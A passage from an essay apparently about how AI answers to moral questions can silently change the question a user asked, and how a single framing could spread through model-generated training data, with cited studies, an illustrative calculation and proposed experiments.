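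If this carries over to moral framings, giving each row of a table the same number of words won't balance the table. A reader who already worries about animals may pass over the row about land, however well the system explains it. Developers could test how compelling readers find each row and rewrite the weak ones, ideally with help from people who use that framing. But Chong and Druckman's frames each favoured one side of a policy, so equally strong opposing frames leave a reader near the middle. There is no such midpoint between two framings that leave the verdict open, so these results don't show whether a reader would understand both or just feel lost, as some of the students who used the conceptual multiverse did.

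People can easily miss a change of question. In a 2011 study, Todd Rogers and Michael Norton showed people a political debate in which a speaker gave an answer about health care. When the moderator had asked about illegal drug use, a related subject, many viewers missed the switch and liked the speaker about as much as if he had answered the question. They judged him much more harshly when the moderator had asked about terrorism. Viewers were more likely to notice the switch when the question stayed on the screen.

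AI answers can probably cause the same problem. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and reads a fluent answer about how to reduce animal suffering, may not realise that the question has changed. The remedy that worked for viewers is easy to copy. A system that reframes a question should repeat the user's words and state the new question beside them.

Both experiments used ordinary political messages, not AI answers, and the results could differ for a chatbot. A chatbot user has just written the question herself, so she may remember it better than a viewer remembers a moderator's. But she may trust a chatbot more than a politician. A direct test would give people the same answer with and without the new question printed above it, then ask them later what the answer was about.

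### How a framing could spread through training data

Today's answers can also affect future models, because developers train models partly on text that other models wrote. A framing could spread this way in five steps:

1. Models answer a moral question with varied positions that share a framing.
2. People publish some of these answers, and developers generate others on purpose as training data.
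3. Developers filter the text for variety, but they compare conclusions or main ideas, so a list with one framing passes.
4. The next model learns from text in which that framing is more common than it was among people.
5. Its answers make the framing more common again.

A small calculation shows how far this might go. Suppose 60 percent of what people write about a question uses framing A and the rest uses framing B. Suppose also that models exaggerate whatever is common, by squaring the odds. Odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4, so the first model uses framing A about 69 percent of the time. From then on, half of each model's training text comes from people and half from the previous model. If $q$ is the share of framing A in the training text, then

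$$q_{\text{next}} = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times \frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$$

The second model uses framing A about 77 percent of the time. The process levels off when framing A makes up 75 percent of the training text and 90 percent of the models' answers. The models' answers then have a framing entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for what people write. Throughout the process, the answers within each framing could still split evenly between "wrong" and "permissible", so someone who checked only the verdicts would see no change.

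These figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that models exaggerate. A model that reproduced the proportions in its training text would stay at 60 percent. Sorensen and colleagues report initial evidence that standard alignment training makes models match the spread of a population's answers less well. This is a reason to take exaggeration seriously, though they measured answers rather than framings.

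Researchers have observed some of the steps separately. Fu and colleagues trained models on lists largely written by other models, after a filter had merged some legal and moral versions of the same idea. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose rare material first, as one would expect a minority framing to be lost. Later work found that keeping the human text alongside the generated text largely prevents the damage. The calculation above also keeps the human text, so framing B declines without disappearing.

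None of these studies followed framings from one generation of models to the next, so the full loop is still a hypothesis. It would be fairly easy to test with small models. Researchers could train several generations on answers to moral questions, label each answer's framing and verdict, and see whether the variety of framings falls while the variety of verdicts stays steady. They would need a sample of human answers from before chatbots were common, because people who read the models' lists may start to pose their own questions in the same way.
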